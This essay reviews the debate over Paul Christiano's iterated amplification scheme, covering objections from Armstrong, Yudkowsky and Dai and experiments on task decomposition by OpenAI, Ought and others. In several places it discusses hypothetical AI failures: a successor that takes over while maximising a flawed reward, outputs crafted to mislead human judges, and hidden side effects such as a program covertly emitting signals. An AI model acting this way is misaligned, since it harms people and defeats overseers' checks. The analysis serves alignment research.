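In his earlier criticism of ALBA, Armstrong described an extreme case. Suppose a reward function r matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few strange ones that people think to test. Each agent trains a more capable successor on r. The goal stays the same from one agent to the next, but eventually one is powerful enough to take over. It pushes the world far outside the tested circumstances and goes on maximising r, with disastrous results for people. A commenter on a later post of Armstrong's gave a simpler example, an AI whose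 fault is that it uses ten times as much energy after each round. If it starts at 1 watt, nobody has reason to object for several rounds, but after ten rounds it uses 10 gigawatts.

Christiano answered that the objection fails if "aligned" describes what an agent is trying to do. If people can clearly see that maximising r would harm them, an agent that trains its successor on r is not trying to do what they want. By "aligned at capacity c" he meant that the agent tries to help on every input, with competence c, and not just that it behaves well on everyday inputs. Another participant replied that people would usually not see the harm until it happened. Christiano allowed that an agent might also generalise catastrophically to unfamiliar situations, and Armstrong said that this probably summed up his whole objection. Both accepted this danger, but Christiano thought it belonged to the general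 task of making machine learning reliable, since it could happen even with a perfect reward function. Armstrong did not think reliability could be separated from the reward function, and said that if the reward function had no problem, ALBA would be needlessly complicated.

Armstrong also argued in his 2018 critique that an assistant often cannot tell whether its small task is harmless. An assistant driving a virtuous person to an important meeting may have to decide whether to run over a pigeon, and the answer depends on whether it is a common city bird or the last male passenger pigeon. Sending the full context to every assistant would defeat the purpose of dividing the work. Dai replied in the comments that Cotra's article, Armstrong's main source, omitted corrigibility. Corrigible assistants need not have a complete and correct set of values, and small errors in learning to be helpful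 may do less damage than small errors in learning values. Dai warned that this advantage might be illusory. Armstrong doubted that corrigibility could deal with people's inconsistent preferences, but Christiano did not see why inconsistency in particular was a problem.

By September 2018 Armstrong had a clearer definition, confirmed by Christiano, in which an aligned agent takes no unaligned actions and also assesses its successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's own ability to preserve it. Armstrong accepted that this property passes through the induction, but found it much less intuitive than "niceness". Unrolling the definition helps show why. To call A[0] aligned is to claim that it acts acceptably, that any successor it approves will act acceptably, that any successor approved by that one will too, and so on to the end of the chain. The inductive step is then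 true by definition, and all the difficulty lies in establishing that A[0] is aligned.

Armstrong suspected that any such property would fail to carry over, would already contain everything we want from a friendly AI, or would be too narrow to be worth preserving. A fourth possibility, which he thought less likely, was that it would work but need only one or two rounds. A commenter disagreed, describing an assistant that wants to help, knows it does not know how, and keeps asking. It might go through many rounds in that state before it learned what people value.

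Someone else worried that the property might not survive many rounds. If it has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each one, it has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving 100 rounds and a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. Smaller steps make each successor easier to check but require more checks. This calculation assumes that failures are independent and permanent, whereas Christiano expected a corrigible system to repair small failures.

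### Which claim the argument breaks

Good people operating a Turing machine are a clear counterexample to the principle that any system composed of aligned agents is aligned. The principle allows no exceptions, so one counterexample is enough to refute it, and anyone can check this one by thinking it through. Christiano accepted the counterexample immediately because he had never relied on the principle.

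The same argument has no fixed target in iterated amplification. Yudkowsky warned at the outset that he might be criticising a straw version, and he complained that the proposal had many free variables whose values seemed to change from one answer to the next. He and Christiano also had different goals. Yudkowsky's test was whether the system's overall behaviour is aligned, which a bureaucracy fails if it causes a disaster because nobody understood what it was doing. The same bureaucracy might pass Christiano's test if nothing inside it was optimising for the wrong thing. Yudkowsky also assumed a search clever enough to exploit the system's members, whereas Christiano intended to build a system that never runs such a search.

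Armstrong's account of an H who stops at the first pleasing plan is closer to an attack, because it specifies what H does, what distillation then rewards and roughly how many rounds the damage would take. But nobody had run it, and it applies only to versions of the scheme in which H chooses plans that way.

They also disagreed about what each side had to show. Yudkowsky wanted Christiano to state the narrower assumption that would make the whole system aligned. Christiano said that nobody was claiming to have solved the alignment problem, and he traced the disagreement to whether people can break cognitive work into pieces. He proposed that they find simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed and run tests on them.

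## Whether hard thinking can be divided into small pieces

Christiano traced his disagreement with Yudkowsky to whether people can break cognitive work into pieces. The capability premise of iterated amplification is that people can turn any question a powerful learning system could answer into a tree of smaller questions, each of which someone can answer without knowing much about the rest.

### Reachable policies and obstructions

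Christiano had stated the premise more formally in October 2016. He used "policy" for any rule that turns an agent's observations into actions, and considered the class of policies that developers can run efficiently, such as those that fit in a ten-layer neural network. Policy C is reachable from policy A if H, working with copies of A, can do at least as well as C. It is also reachable if a chain of policies in the class leads from A to C, each no better than what H could do with copies of the one before. Ideally, every policy in the class would be reachable from a policy that does nothing. An obstruction divides the class into a lower and an upper group, where H cannot use any policy in the lower group to match any policy in the upper group.

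In his example, a person's brain encodes a random function f, which takes a string of bits and returns a single bit. The only way to find its value is to read the string to the person, one bit per second, and hear the answer. If a session lasts a day, no copy of the person can hear more than 86,400 bits. The copies can pool their answers about shorter strings, but because f is random, those answers give no information about a string one bit longer, so more rounds do not help.

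Christiano later credited Dai with pointing out this "tight impossibility argument". It is one of the clearest objections in the dispute, and it refutes the claim that amplification can recover every ability a person has. Christiano did not mind losing f if it was only random bits, since other random bits would do as well. He was more concerned about the case where f encodes how to make accurate predictions, because a rival that knew f might win. But he had never expected amplification to supply facts about the world without contact with the world. The example does not refute the weaker claim he needed, that people who had never learned a task could still work out how to do it, given enough copies of themselves and the relevant data.

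Whether a task can be divided in principle, whether dividing it is practical, and whether dividing it is safe are separate questions, but the participants often discussed decomposition as if it were a single claim. Suppose H wants to know whether a theorem has a proof of at most a thousand characters. H can check every string up to that length, and each check is easy, but there are far too many strings to finish. The search is at least safe, because no string can make a proof-checker accept a false theorem. If H instead searches every thousand-character essay for the most persuasive economic plan, the search is just as impractical, and it is also unsafe, because the winning essay may be persuasive because it is misleading.

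### Hessian-free optimisation

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name a bottleneck that this kind of system could not pass. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky explained that this was hard, partly because the clearest example would be a task for which nobody yet had a precise algorithm. He still offered an example, involving copies of an agent that starts out knowing only concrete arithmetic, runs for at most one day in total, and is clever enough to understand algebra by the end of it. He asked how these copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation without just operating a Turing machine that runs a general AI.

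Hessian-free optimisation trains a neural network using both the slope and the curvature of its error. It does this without writing out the full table of second derivatives (the Hessian), which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Yudkowsky chose it as an example because, although acceleration is a good enough metaphor for a second derivative, he knew of no metaphor that would let someone who doesn't understand calculus mathematically use this method in a design.

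He also thought Christiano was starting with agents less intelligent than an average person, and he doubted that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

Christiano had set himself a similar puzzle in 2016. Copies of H, who has never encountered calculus, must together write a very good textbook on general relativity, and each copy has only one day. Perhaps no copy could come to understand the theory in that time, whatever it was shown. The copies would then have to write correct explanations of a theory none of them understood, which Christiano thought sounded hard.

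Without Yudkowsky's condition about the Turing machine, decomposition is trivially possible, since people can operate any such machine by following written rules. By adding it, he was asking for a division that is safe as well as possible.

In another thread, Christiano argued that calculus was the wrong kind of example, because people can distribute anything they can formalise. In his view, intuition only gets them faster to conclusions they could also reach by following formal rules. Someone who knows only algebra can apply the rule that the derivative of x³ is 3x² without knowing what a derivative is. He recognised that this raised the problem of optimisation daemons again, since people who manipulate symbols mechanically may not notice them.

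Christiano still expected people to converge on good enough answers, and told Yudkowsky that the obvious way to persuade him was to run the experiment. They could not run it literally, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. Christiano expected to manage tasks that he himself thought looked even harder, but he did not know which tasks Yudkowsky would consider harder, and wanted Yudkowsky's predictions first. Shah had a weak intuition that many important tasks are hard to decompose, and he also hoped that experiments like those Ought was planning would settle the question.

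Yudkowsky's challenge specifies the agents, the time limit and the goal, which is more than most of the objections did. It is still a question rather than an attack, because he did not show that every way of dividing the work must fail. Christiano did not describe a way that would succeed, either.

### One week at a time

The commenter who had compared the members of the tree to ants believed that uploading a human mind to a computer would take a competent scientist at least a year of general reasoning. Christiano asked whether this meant that 100,000 scientists, each thinking for a week, one after another, could not match one scientist thinking for a year. Together they would have about 1,900 years of thinking time. He could imagine believing this about problems that need unusual creativity or concepts that people have to manipulate intuitively, or if each person saw fewer than 100 bits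 of input. He could not see how it would be true of brain uploading when each scientist had a week.

The commenter conceded that a week per person might be enough. If a newcomer needed a day or two to absorb what the others had learned, most of the week would be left for progress. But if each person could work for only 30 minutes, nobody could hold enough of the problem in mind to advance it, and the knowledge would have to be spread across people who understood none of it.

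A different commenter doubted that even a week would be enough. In some procedures, everything that matters fits into a compact record, which one worker can update and hand to the next. In creative science, the commenter thought, the state of the work is often too broad to compress, so each scientist might spend the whole week catching up and then leave the next one to do the same. The commenter's example was an improved AlphaGo that refines its intuition during a game. What it learned on one branch of the search would change how it judged the others, so workers on separate branches would have to communicate.

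Christiano's solution was to divide the knowledge as well as the work. One person could represent constraint A and another constraint B, while a third worked with "the theory that satisfies both" without knowing either in detail. If one branch needed something from another, the person there could rerun that entire branch as a subquestion. This would be very wasteful if people did all the work, but training runs only a few nodes of the tree at a time, and the distilled model stands in for the rest. He asked for a specific example of a kind of scientific understanding that many short-lived people could not share between them. The commenter's description of creative science explains why such a kind might exist, but does not identify one.

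### Searching for an insight

In a comment on *Prize for probable problems*, Dai raised a different kind of thinking, creative insight, in which someone works on a problem for hours or years and then a solution suddenly appears. He guessed that the brain has been building and testing ways of looking at the problem, then using them to guide a search. People cannot observe how they do this, so H would not know what subquestions to ask. Dai suggested that Ought include creative insight among its test tasks.

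Christiano answered that if a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards, can learn to be creative, then amplification can too, because H can carry out the same enormous search inside the amplification step. Dai objected that this would be exponentially slow. Saunders used a puzzle whose solution is a string of d bits to explain how the rounds might make the search practical.

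Suppose each puzzle has exactly one solution. Trying every d-bit string takes up to 2^d checks, which is 1,024 when d is 10 and 1,048,576 when d is 20. H and copies of A[0] first search the 10-bit puzzles in full. Distillation trains A[1] on the results, and A[1] learns some shortcuts, such as which opening bits can't begin a solution. H and copies of A[1] then search the 20-bit puzzles, using the shortcuts to abandon branches that can't contain the solution.

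A blind search follows two branches at every bit. If the shortcuts reduce that to an average of about 1.41, the square root of 2, the 20-bit search takes 1.41²⁰, or about 1,024 checks, the same as the first round. At 30 bits, a blind search takes more than a billion checks, and a search limited to 1,024 can follow an average of only about 1.26 branches per bit. The shortcuts therefore have to improve every round, and H has to be able to use what the previous assistant learned.

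Christiano pointed out that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, already uses what it learns in one round to search deeper in the next.

Dai replied with a counterexample. Suppose A[1] has learned that the first bit of the solution almost always matches the parity of the puzzle's description (whether it contains an odd number of ones). When this shortcut holds, it halves the work on a 10-bit puzzle, from 1,024 checks to 512. H now faces an 11-bit puzzle and asks one copy of A[1] for a solution beginning with 0 and another for one beginning with 1. The shortcut doesn't help either copy, because it predicts only the first bit, which H has already fixed. Each copy still has to find the other 10 bits, so the two may need 2,048 checks between them, as many as a blind search. If H knew the shortcut, H could start with the more promising half. But the shortcut is stored somewhere in A[1]'s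 weights, and H can't read it there or get it by asking A[1].

Saunders suggested another kind of question: "How likely is the search on strings starting with 0 to return a complete solution?" A[1] can learn to answer this quickly, and H can search the likelier half first. If the parity shortcut is right 95 per cent of the time, and H always finishes one half before starting the other, the search takes about 1,075 checks on average. If H chose the first half by a coin toss, the average would be 1,536. The worst case is 2,048 either way, as Saunders acknowledged.

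Dai objected that this works only if H knows in advance what form the shortcut will take. A[1] might instead have learned to run some algorithm G that takes the puzzle and produces a list of guesses to check in order. Estimates about the opening bits might capture very little of the information in that list.

Saunders answered that H needs only enough shortcuts to keep extending the search each round, not all of them. AlphaGo's original move predictor, for instance, did not learn everything the expert players knew, but it learned enough to guide the search. He also suggested that a capable enough learner might apply G directly to longer puzzles. The simple methods of the time were bad at this, and Saunders accepted that over some range of ability, an unaligned agent might solve a problem that an aligned one could not. He hoped learners would move past that range.

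He was not sure that this fully answered Dai, and thought it would help to find a concrete problem that people can solve but whose shortcuts do not carry over from small cases to large ones. Finding a string that produces a given cryptographic hash would not qualify, because people cannot do that.

The parity example is a weak counterexample by itself, because the shortcut saves only half the work and Saunders's extra question recovers most of the saving. Dai's general version is much harder to answer. Saunders had no method for reusing an arbitrary G, though Dai had not shown that the scheme needs such a method.

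### Keeping the search safe

A blind search may also turn up solutions that fool H, as Christiano acknowledged. Saunders thought human creativity mostly avoids this because people's shortcuts steer them towards harmless ideas and they give up after a limited search. As Saunders understood it, Christiano planned to use whatever shortcuts people can articulate, limit the search, and accept worse solutions in return for corrigibility.

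Dai did not think rivals would accept the same limit. They could train an AI by reinforcement learning in increasingly complex virtual environments and let it develop its own shortcuts. Christiano thought that matching such a system was clearly possible if one did not care about alignment. He thought the hard part was carrying out the search without introducing harmful optimisation, and he did not think this depended on what H could do. His reply addressed Dai's doubt about whether the division was possible but left open whether it could be safe.

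One entrant in the prize contest thought H might start a search without meaning to. H only has to ask "What would happen if I did this?" and "How good would that be?" repeatedly, and the search will go wrong if H misjudges some of the outcomes. The entrant doubted that anyone could write rules to prevent this, or that writing them would be easier than writing safe rules for an ordinary computer.

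Dai concluded that the scheme could seemingly be aligned if H divided tasks finely enough, or match the best performance if H did not, but could not do both. He was thinking partly of translation, where a skilled person may need to take in a whole passage at once. Christiano replied that Dai expected the scheme to compete with too much.

### What the aligned system has to match

In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano limited his current work to two families of techniques. One is model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns which actions bring rewards without building a model of their consequences. The other is AlphaZero-style learning, which uses such a model to search ahead. He thought these were the most likely forms of powerful AI in the short term and particularly hard to align, and he expected work on them to produce widely applicable methods. He was not yet trying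 to compete with other kinds of AI.

Dai asked how this could be a stable target. A powerful enough reinforcement learning agent will learn to reason symbolically and run arbitrary programs, so it could emulate any other AI or turn itself into one. In one natural sense, then, competing with reinforcement learning means competing with every kind of AI. Christiano answered that he wanted an aligned version of the optimisation done by the learning algorithm, "not all optimization that the RL agent will eventually decide to do". As a test, he suggested that a problem was outside his scope if it would also arise with a human who was secure against manipulation.

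The choice of target determines which counterexamples count:

| Something the aligned system cannot match | Target: a particular learning algorithm | Target: anything the trained agent later does |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut that the rival learns and reuses during training | Counts | Counts |
| Expertise that the rival later gets by copying skilled people | Does not count | Counts |
| A new kind of AI that the rival designs and runs | Does not count | Counts |
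| A problem that neither system can solve | Does not count | Does not count |

The narrower target excludes the random function f, because a rival that learns from scratch would not know f either. Dai's general version of the parity example still applies, because if ordinary training can learn G and use it on longer puzzles while H's system cannot, iterated amplification has failed to match the learning algorithm itself.

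Dai could see no clear line between thinking that an agent has learned to do internally and a separate technique that it has decided to use. If the rival's network learns to run the algorithm G within its own weights, Christiano's system would have to match that. If the rival instead writes G as a program and runs it on another computer, G looks more like the external aids that Christiano left out, even though the algorithm and the advantage to the rival's owner are the same.

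The narrower target lets researchers fix an algorithm, a set of tasks and a budget, then compare the two systems, but success would also achieve less. Christiano hoped his approach would scale indefinitely for a given AI design, but he expected each new technique to bring a new alignment problem, and people could still die because their aligned AI failed to solve the next one. Dai found this hard to reconcile with Christiano's estimate that AI risk would reduce the future's expected value by only 10 to 20 per cent.

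*Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview summary by the research group AI Impacts, lists among his differences with MIRI's researchers that they were under less pressure to match unaligned systems. A participant in a related discussion thought MIRI hoped either to persuade mainstream researchers to adopt its designs or to gain a decisive lead in a few important areas. A developer with such a lead might be able to use a division of work that was safe but slow. Christiano wanted a method that would still be useful to developers without that kind of lead.

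## Experiments on dividing problems and their results

Christiano wanted to settle the argument about decomposition by experiment, and several groups tried. The researchers chose the tasks themselves rather than agreeing on them with the critics, so it is often unclear what a bad result would have refuted.

### Toy tasks with a program in place of the person

In their 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues ran the whole loop of amplification and distillation on five algorithmic tasks. A hand-written program took the place of the human, H, and split up each kind of question.

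In one task, the model was given a rule for shuffling up to 64 items and had to say where a particular item would end up after k shuffles. H halved k, so to find where item 1 goes after four shuffles, H asks the assistant where it goes after two. If the answer is position 2, H asks where an item in position 2 goes after two more. H can also look up the effect of a single shuffle, and these lookups are always correct.

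H can work out two or three shuffles without help. For 63 shuffles, it needs an assistant that is reliable at 31, which has to learn from sessions that relied on answers about 15, and so on down through 7 and 3. Errors accumulate with each level. If the assistant is right about 31 shuffles 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, both of the answers H needs are correct only about 90 per cent of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw slightly lower accuracy at each further level, but the assistant still learned the task.

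For comparison, the researchers also trained models directly on the correct answers. Amplification was at worst modestly slower and took about twice as much computation per question. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used none apart from the lookups. Amplification also needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H, depending on the task, because a second model learned to predict how H would split up a question and then stood in for H.

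Another task was to find the shortest route between two points in a network. H asks the assistant for a good first step, then gets a second candidate, either from the assistant or by picking a neighbouring point at random. H keeps whichever one the assistant judges to be closer to the destination. The assistant's judgements are worthless at first, but H can check directly whether two points are joined. H therefore gets one-step routes right, and the assistant can then learn longer routes from those.

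The assistants improved without an outside score, which is some evidence against a general form of Yudkowsky's worry about the Go-playing network guided only by its own evaluations. However, H had a sound method and true lookups, which a person thinking about economic policy would not have. If the runs had failed, they would have shown that this way of training was unstable, which a better learning algorithm might have fixed.

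Christiano and colleagues said that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The experiments also tested capability rather than alignment, because there was no person for the model to manipulate.

### Programmers in relay

Ought's experiments used people. Ought (2018) described two tools, Mosaic and Relay. In Mosaic, each participant saw only one subquestion from the tree. In Relay, participants took turns editing a shared workspace under a strict time limit, but they did not have to split up the problem. To save effort, Ought could also use "oracles", participants with full background information and no time limit, to answer the subquestions from which it would learn least about decomposition, and leave the rest to the other participants.

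Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 paper, came up with the idea for Relay. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a trial that ran from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code. One of the simpler ones is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes to read the problem and the notes so far, add to the notes or the code, and hand over to someone new.

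The 103 volunteers solved only four of the 40 problems they started, but they worked for just 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes, so many of the relays stopped before even a solo player would have been sure to finish. Fifteen of the 40 problems had chains of five people or fewer.

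The longer chains are more informative. One problem passed through 41 players, who spent close to seven hours on it in total, and the final code still had a one-line bug that no player could find in ten minutes. On another problem, the answer was off by only 0.00000001 after 13 attempts. On a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on one another's work and got the right answer.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task. On a problem about prime numbers, for example, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do without understanding the rest of the problem. Players of at least one problem realized on their own that they should spend some whole turns tidying the notes.

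Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone. Goldhaber later said that he could not tell whether to blame the choice of problems, the teams or the software, and that there was not much to conclude about the larger question.

The trial illustrates the objection that each newcomer might spend all their time catching up. But Christiano's example gave each scientist a week, about a thousand times longer than a relay turn. The players also worked in a chain rather than a tree, with one growing record that everyone had to read. Goldhaber and Evans wrote that Relay would be less relevant if the tree structure turned out to matter.

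### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought then switched from having people divide up tasks to having them divide up the evaluation of an expert's work, as *Progress Update October 2019* (2019) reports. By that point, more than 60 participants were contributing a total of over 150 hours a week.

Ought (2020) published results from this work as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, true or not, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

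Each judge saw a single step, consisting of a claim, the evidence for it and the rebuttals, but not the review itself. The judge then estimated how likely the claim was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

Unlike the relay, the design includes an expert who argues for a claim they know is false. A good result would therefore have been modest evidence about safety as well as capability, because the method has to catch someone trying to mislead the judges.

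At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. Depth 1 added quotations, and depth 2 added subclaims with quotations for each. Ought chose how to combine the judgements separately for each depth, after seeing the data, so that more than 80 per cent of the claims it accepted would be true:

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
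| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been 51 per cent accurate. At depth 2, the method accepted only one false claim but rejected more than half of the true ones. Ought did not claim a significant difference between depths 1 and 2.

The best setting at depth 2 was very strict. It used nearly the lowest estimate that any judge gave for a step, and required that estimate to be above 23 per cent. If Ought had instead used the median and required more than 75 per cent, accuracy would have dropped to 55 per cent. Ought called the method brittle. The judges disagreed widely, and on average they tended to believe claims, even false ones.

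Some of the mistakes show what is lost when a judge sees only one step. In one case, an expert claimed that a film was about high-school activists and quoted the phrases "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults. Several remarks in the review made this clear, including one that a character had graduated from college, but no single short quotation did. In another case, the main claim was that a reviewer was pleased that a banned film's political message was spreading, but the subclaims established only that he was pleased the film was spreading. In fact, he was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could see the gap but could not point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

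Ought proposed fixing the second problem by allowing explanations in rebuttals, and expected larger trees to help with evidence spread over a whole passage. Both changes are reasonable, and the poor results apply only to the set of rules that was tested. But Ought had not tried either change, so the experiment gives little reason to expect deeper trees to be reliable. The stated aim was to show that accuracy rises with depth, and a trial that reached depth 5 without any improvement would have been much stronger evidence against the approach.

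### Summarising novels

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied decomposition to a task that takes a person many hours. Christiano was one of the OpenAI project's two managers. A fixed program cut a novel into passages, and a version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, repeating the step until one summary covered the whole book. If each level shortens the text to a fifth of its length, four levels reduce a novel of 200,000 words to 320.

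At each level of the tree, people wrote sample summaries or chose the better of two written by the model, and the researchers trained the model on these samples and choices. People judging a summary compared it only with the text directly below it, which might itself be a set of summaries, so they did not need to have read the book. Wu and colleagues calculated that collecting the same kind of feedback from people who had read the whole book would cost more than 50 times as much per example.

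To test the result, they paid people to read 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. Two readers per book wrote their own summaries and rated the others on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15 per cent scored 5. Some human summaries scored no higher, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like a list of events.

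Mistakes at the bottom of the tree carried through to the top. If each of four levels keeps 90 per cent of what matters, the final summary keeps about 66 per cent. Wu and colleagues found that ratings for whole books were well below those for any single step. Training on the whole tree was no better than training on one small part near the bottom, and their last whole-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. One possible reason they gave is that each new model writes summaries unlike those it learned from, so the upper levels always receive unfamiliar input.

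*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* warned that task decomposition "could be fundamentally limiting". In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given only that passage and the summaries of earlier ones, and it reported a marriage proposal. In a mystery, a detail may matter only because of what happens 200 pages later. Resentment between two characters may build through hints that are each too small to put in a chapter summary.

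The first of these failures probably came from this particular tree. A person using amplification could have asked a follow-up question, such as "Was this a proposal or an invitation to dance?", but the fixed program never went back to the text. The small hints are harder to recover, because nobody reading the chapter summaries would know what to ask. This illustrates the earlier objection that some work is too broad to compress, although a reader could still send copies back to look for signs of resentment in every chapter. Wu and colleagues thought that letting the model learn how to divide the work might help with some of these problems but not all.

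The project also produced evidence on whether to distill by imitation or by scoring. On short passages, a model trained on 10,000 sample summaries and 10,000 comparisons did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 sample summaries, and a comparison took a third as long to collect as a summary. Scoring was therefore more efficient here. But it also rewards answers that please a judge for the wrong reasons more than imitation does, and the ratings were not designed to detect such answers.

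### What the failures meant

In 2022, an alignment researcher argued that anyone with experience of companies should have expected the relay result. Businesses have had strong incentives for centuries to divide thinking among people who each understand only part of a problem, and in the researcher's experience they are bad at it. A business owner who knows contract law will usually end up with a better contract than an owner working with a lawyer, because the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants and the owner doesn't know which of those wishes have legal consequences. The researcher presented this as a one-sided intuition rather than a considered judgement.

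A relay player had also told the critic that the shared notes were mostly useless and that problems were usually solved by one person, often the same one, who ignored the notes and did everything in a single turn. Goldhaber and Evans's account of Prize Strings does not fit this description, but the other player's complaint about ten-page documents does.

One defender of the approach replied that they had also predicted the relay result. Before anyone played, they had guessed that one hard problem would take more than 50 times as long by relay as alone, and might never be solved. They would have been much more hopeful with 30-minute turns. If a critic and a defender both expected the players to struggle, the result could not show which of them was right about iterated amplification. Another participant thought Ought had deliberately chosen tasks where success would support a case for safety,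 not tasks where failure would rule the approach out.

The other replies concerned the comparison with companies. Copies of one model have no careers to protect, and they can all use a procedure that someone worked out once, whereas a company has to train each employee. The tree can also be far larger than any company. The critic accepted the point about shared procedures but wanted someone to test it on people first. The critic also observed that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

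A fellow sceptic of HCH questioned the comparison on other grounds. Economists mostly explain the inefficiency of organisations by their members' conflicting interests, so an organisation whose members all want the same thing might avoid most of it. The critic answered that start-ups of about 20 people who largely share a goal still have trouble coordinating, because it is hard to know who needs what. Someone else gave the example of a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another but had no easy way to communicate how much a risk would affect the others, so they spent hours each week negotiating rules, until they put a price on each unit of infection risk and let everyone decide for themselves.

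In 2018, Christiano and colleagues had drawn the opposite lesson from organisations, arguing that they often greatly outperform individuals despite office politics and the need to work in parallel. They also argued that collaboration does not have to be efficient, because ten copies that do only 10 per cent better than one still provide a useful target for training. If ability could be measured on a simple scale and distillation lost nothing, 25 rounds of 10 per cent would multiply ability by nearly 11. A relay is therefore a problem for the scheme if it never gets further than one person could, but not necessarily if it just takes several times as much labour. The 2018 trial was too short to distinguish between these cases.

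The critic also described a failure that would matter more for alignment. Someone far down the tree might ignore their subquestion and answer that the person at the top urgently needs to hear about X. If the argument is catchy, the next person may pass it up the tree. In an enormous tree, many such messages would compete, and the catchiest would reach the top whether or not they were true. Christiano had already named the spread of such ideas as one of the pressures he was struggling with. Ought's trees averaged about four steps, far too few for this competition to develop, so their results are not evidence for or against it.

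### A million steps by language model

More recent experiments have used language models in place of people. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

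Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. For each move, the system kept requesting answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw away replies that were very long or badly formatted, because these were more likely to be wrong. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

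Let p be the probability that a single reply is right, k the lead an answer needs, and s the number of moves. If errors are independent and each move has only one tempting wrong answer, the chance of finishing without an error is

P = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

If each reply has a probability p = 0.999 of being correct, accepting the first reply (k = 1) gives practically no chance of completing just over a million moves without an error. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35 per cent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. The relay had no comparable check to catch the bug that 41 players passed along.

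The calculation depends on the errors being independent, and they mostly were. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times. But in the full run some moves caused repeated trouble, including one that took 18 rounds. Voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the copies share, so it would do little to address Armstrong's worry that a bias common to all the assistants could steer H.

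The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide. The position of the disks is a short, complete record of what the next worker needs, and the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into single moves. They did this to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one. Yudkowsky's challenge to reinvent Hessian-free optimisation and Dai's doubts about creative insight were about the insight needed to make a plan. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system could find good decompositions itself. If their system had failed, the fault might have been in the voting or the model rather than the decomposition. Its success showed only capability, since every move had a known right answer.

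They report that companies increasingly divide tasks among small, specialised language models to improve reliability and save money. This resembles amplification, but the system divides the task each time it runs. Meyerson and colleagues did not train a new model on the million moves. Wu and colleagues likewise did not train a model to go straight from a book to its summary, partly because such a model would have had to read far more text at once than theirs could. Of these experiments, only the 2018 toy tasks repeatedly trained a single model to answer directly what it had previously answered with help. In those tasks, H was a program whose method was known to be correct.

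## Whether an imperfect copy of a safe system stays safe

The toy tasks of 2018 measured how much ability survives distillation, but the distillation premise also requires the new model to keep the alignment of the system it copies. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about whether it would, without experiments, starting from a case they agreed on, a perfect copy.

### Exact imitation

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky called exact imitation the most interesting idea in the scheme. A model that did exactly what a person would do in every situation would be just as aligned as that person. The same is not true of a model that learns to maximise the person's approval. Yudkowsky was more or less content to hand Christiano, or the researcher Carl Shulman, "the keys to the universe" and expect them back.

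One commenter thought this assumption could wreck the world, because giving people with good values that much power gives others a reason to fake good values. Even a decent person might choose to rule alone if that were worth 100 to them and a fair utopia were worth 99 to everyone. This objection is to the choice of person, though, and a perfect copy would still be as safe as the original.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano expected a perfect copy. Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone exactly is usually harder than outperforming them. For example, it is harder to build a program whose Go play a scholar can't tell from the old master Shuusaku's than one that beats him. People are much cleverer than pocket calculators, but they can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that passed a strict imitation test would need every human ability the test could reveal, as well as its own, and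 would probably be smarter than anyone alive. Christiano agreed, and said he had never meant to rely on perfect imitation for safety.

### The X-and-only-X problem

Perfect imitation would avoid what Yudkowsky called the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Solving the cube is X, and it is easy to test and train for, because the developers can run the program on scrambled cubes, check that it solves them and count its moves. But the program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that transmits mobile phone signals. This hidden side effect, Y, would not change the program's score. The developers could add a test for phone signals, but it would not catch any other Y they had not thought of.

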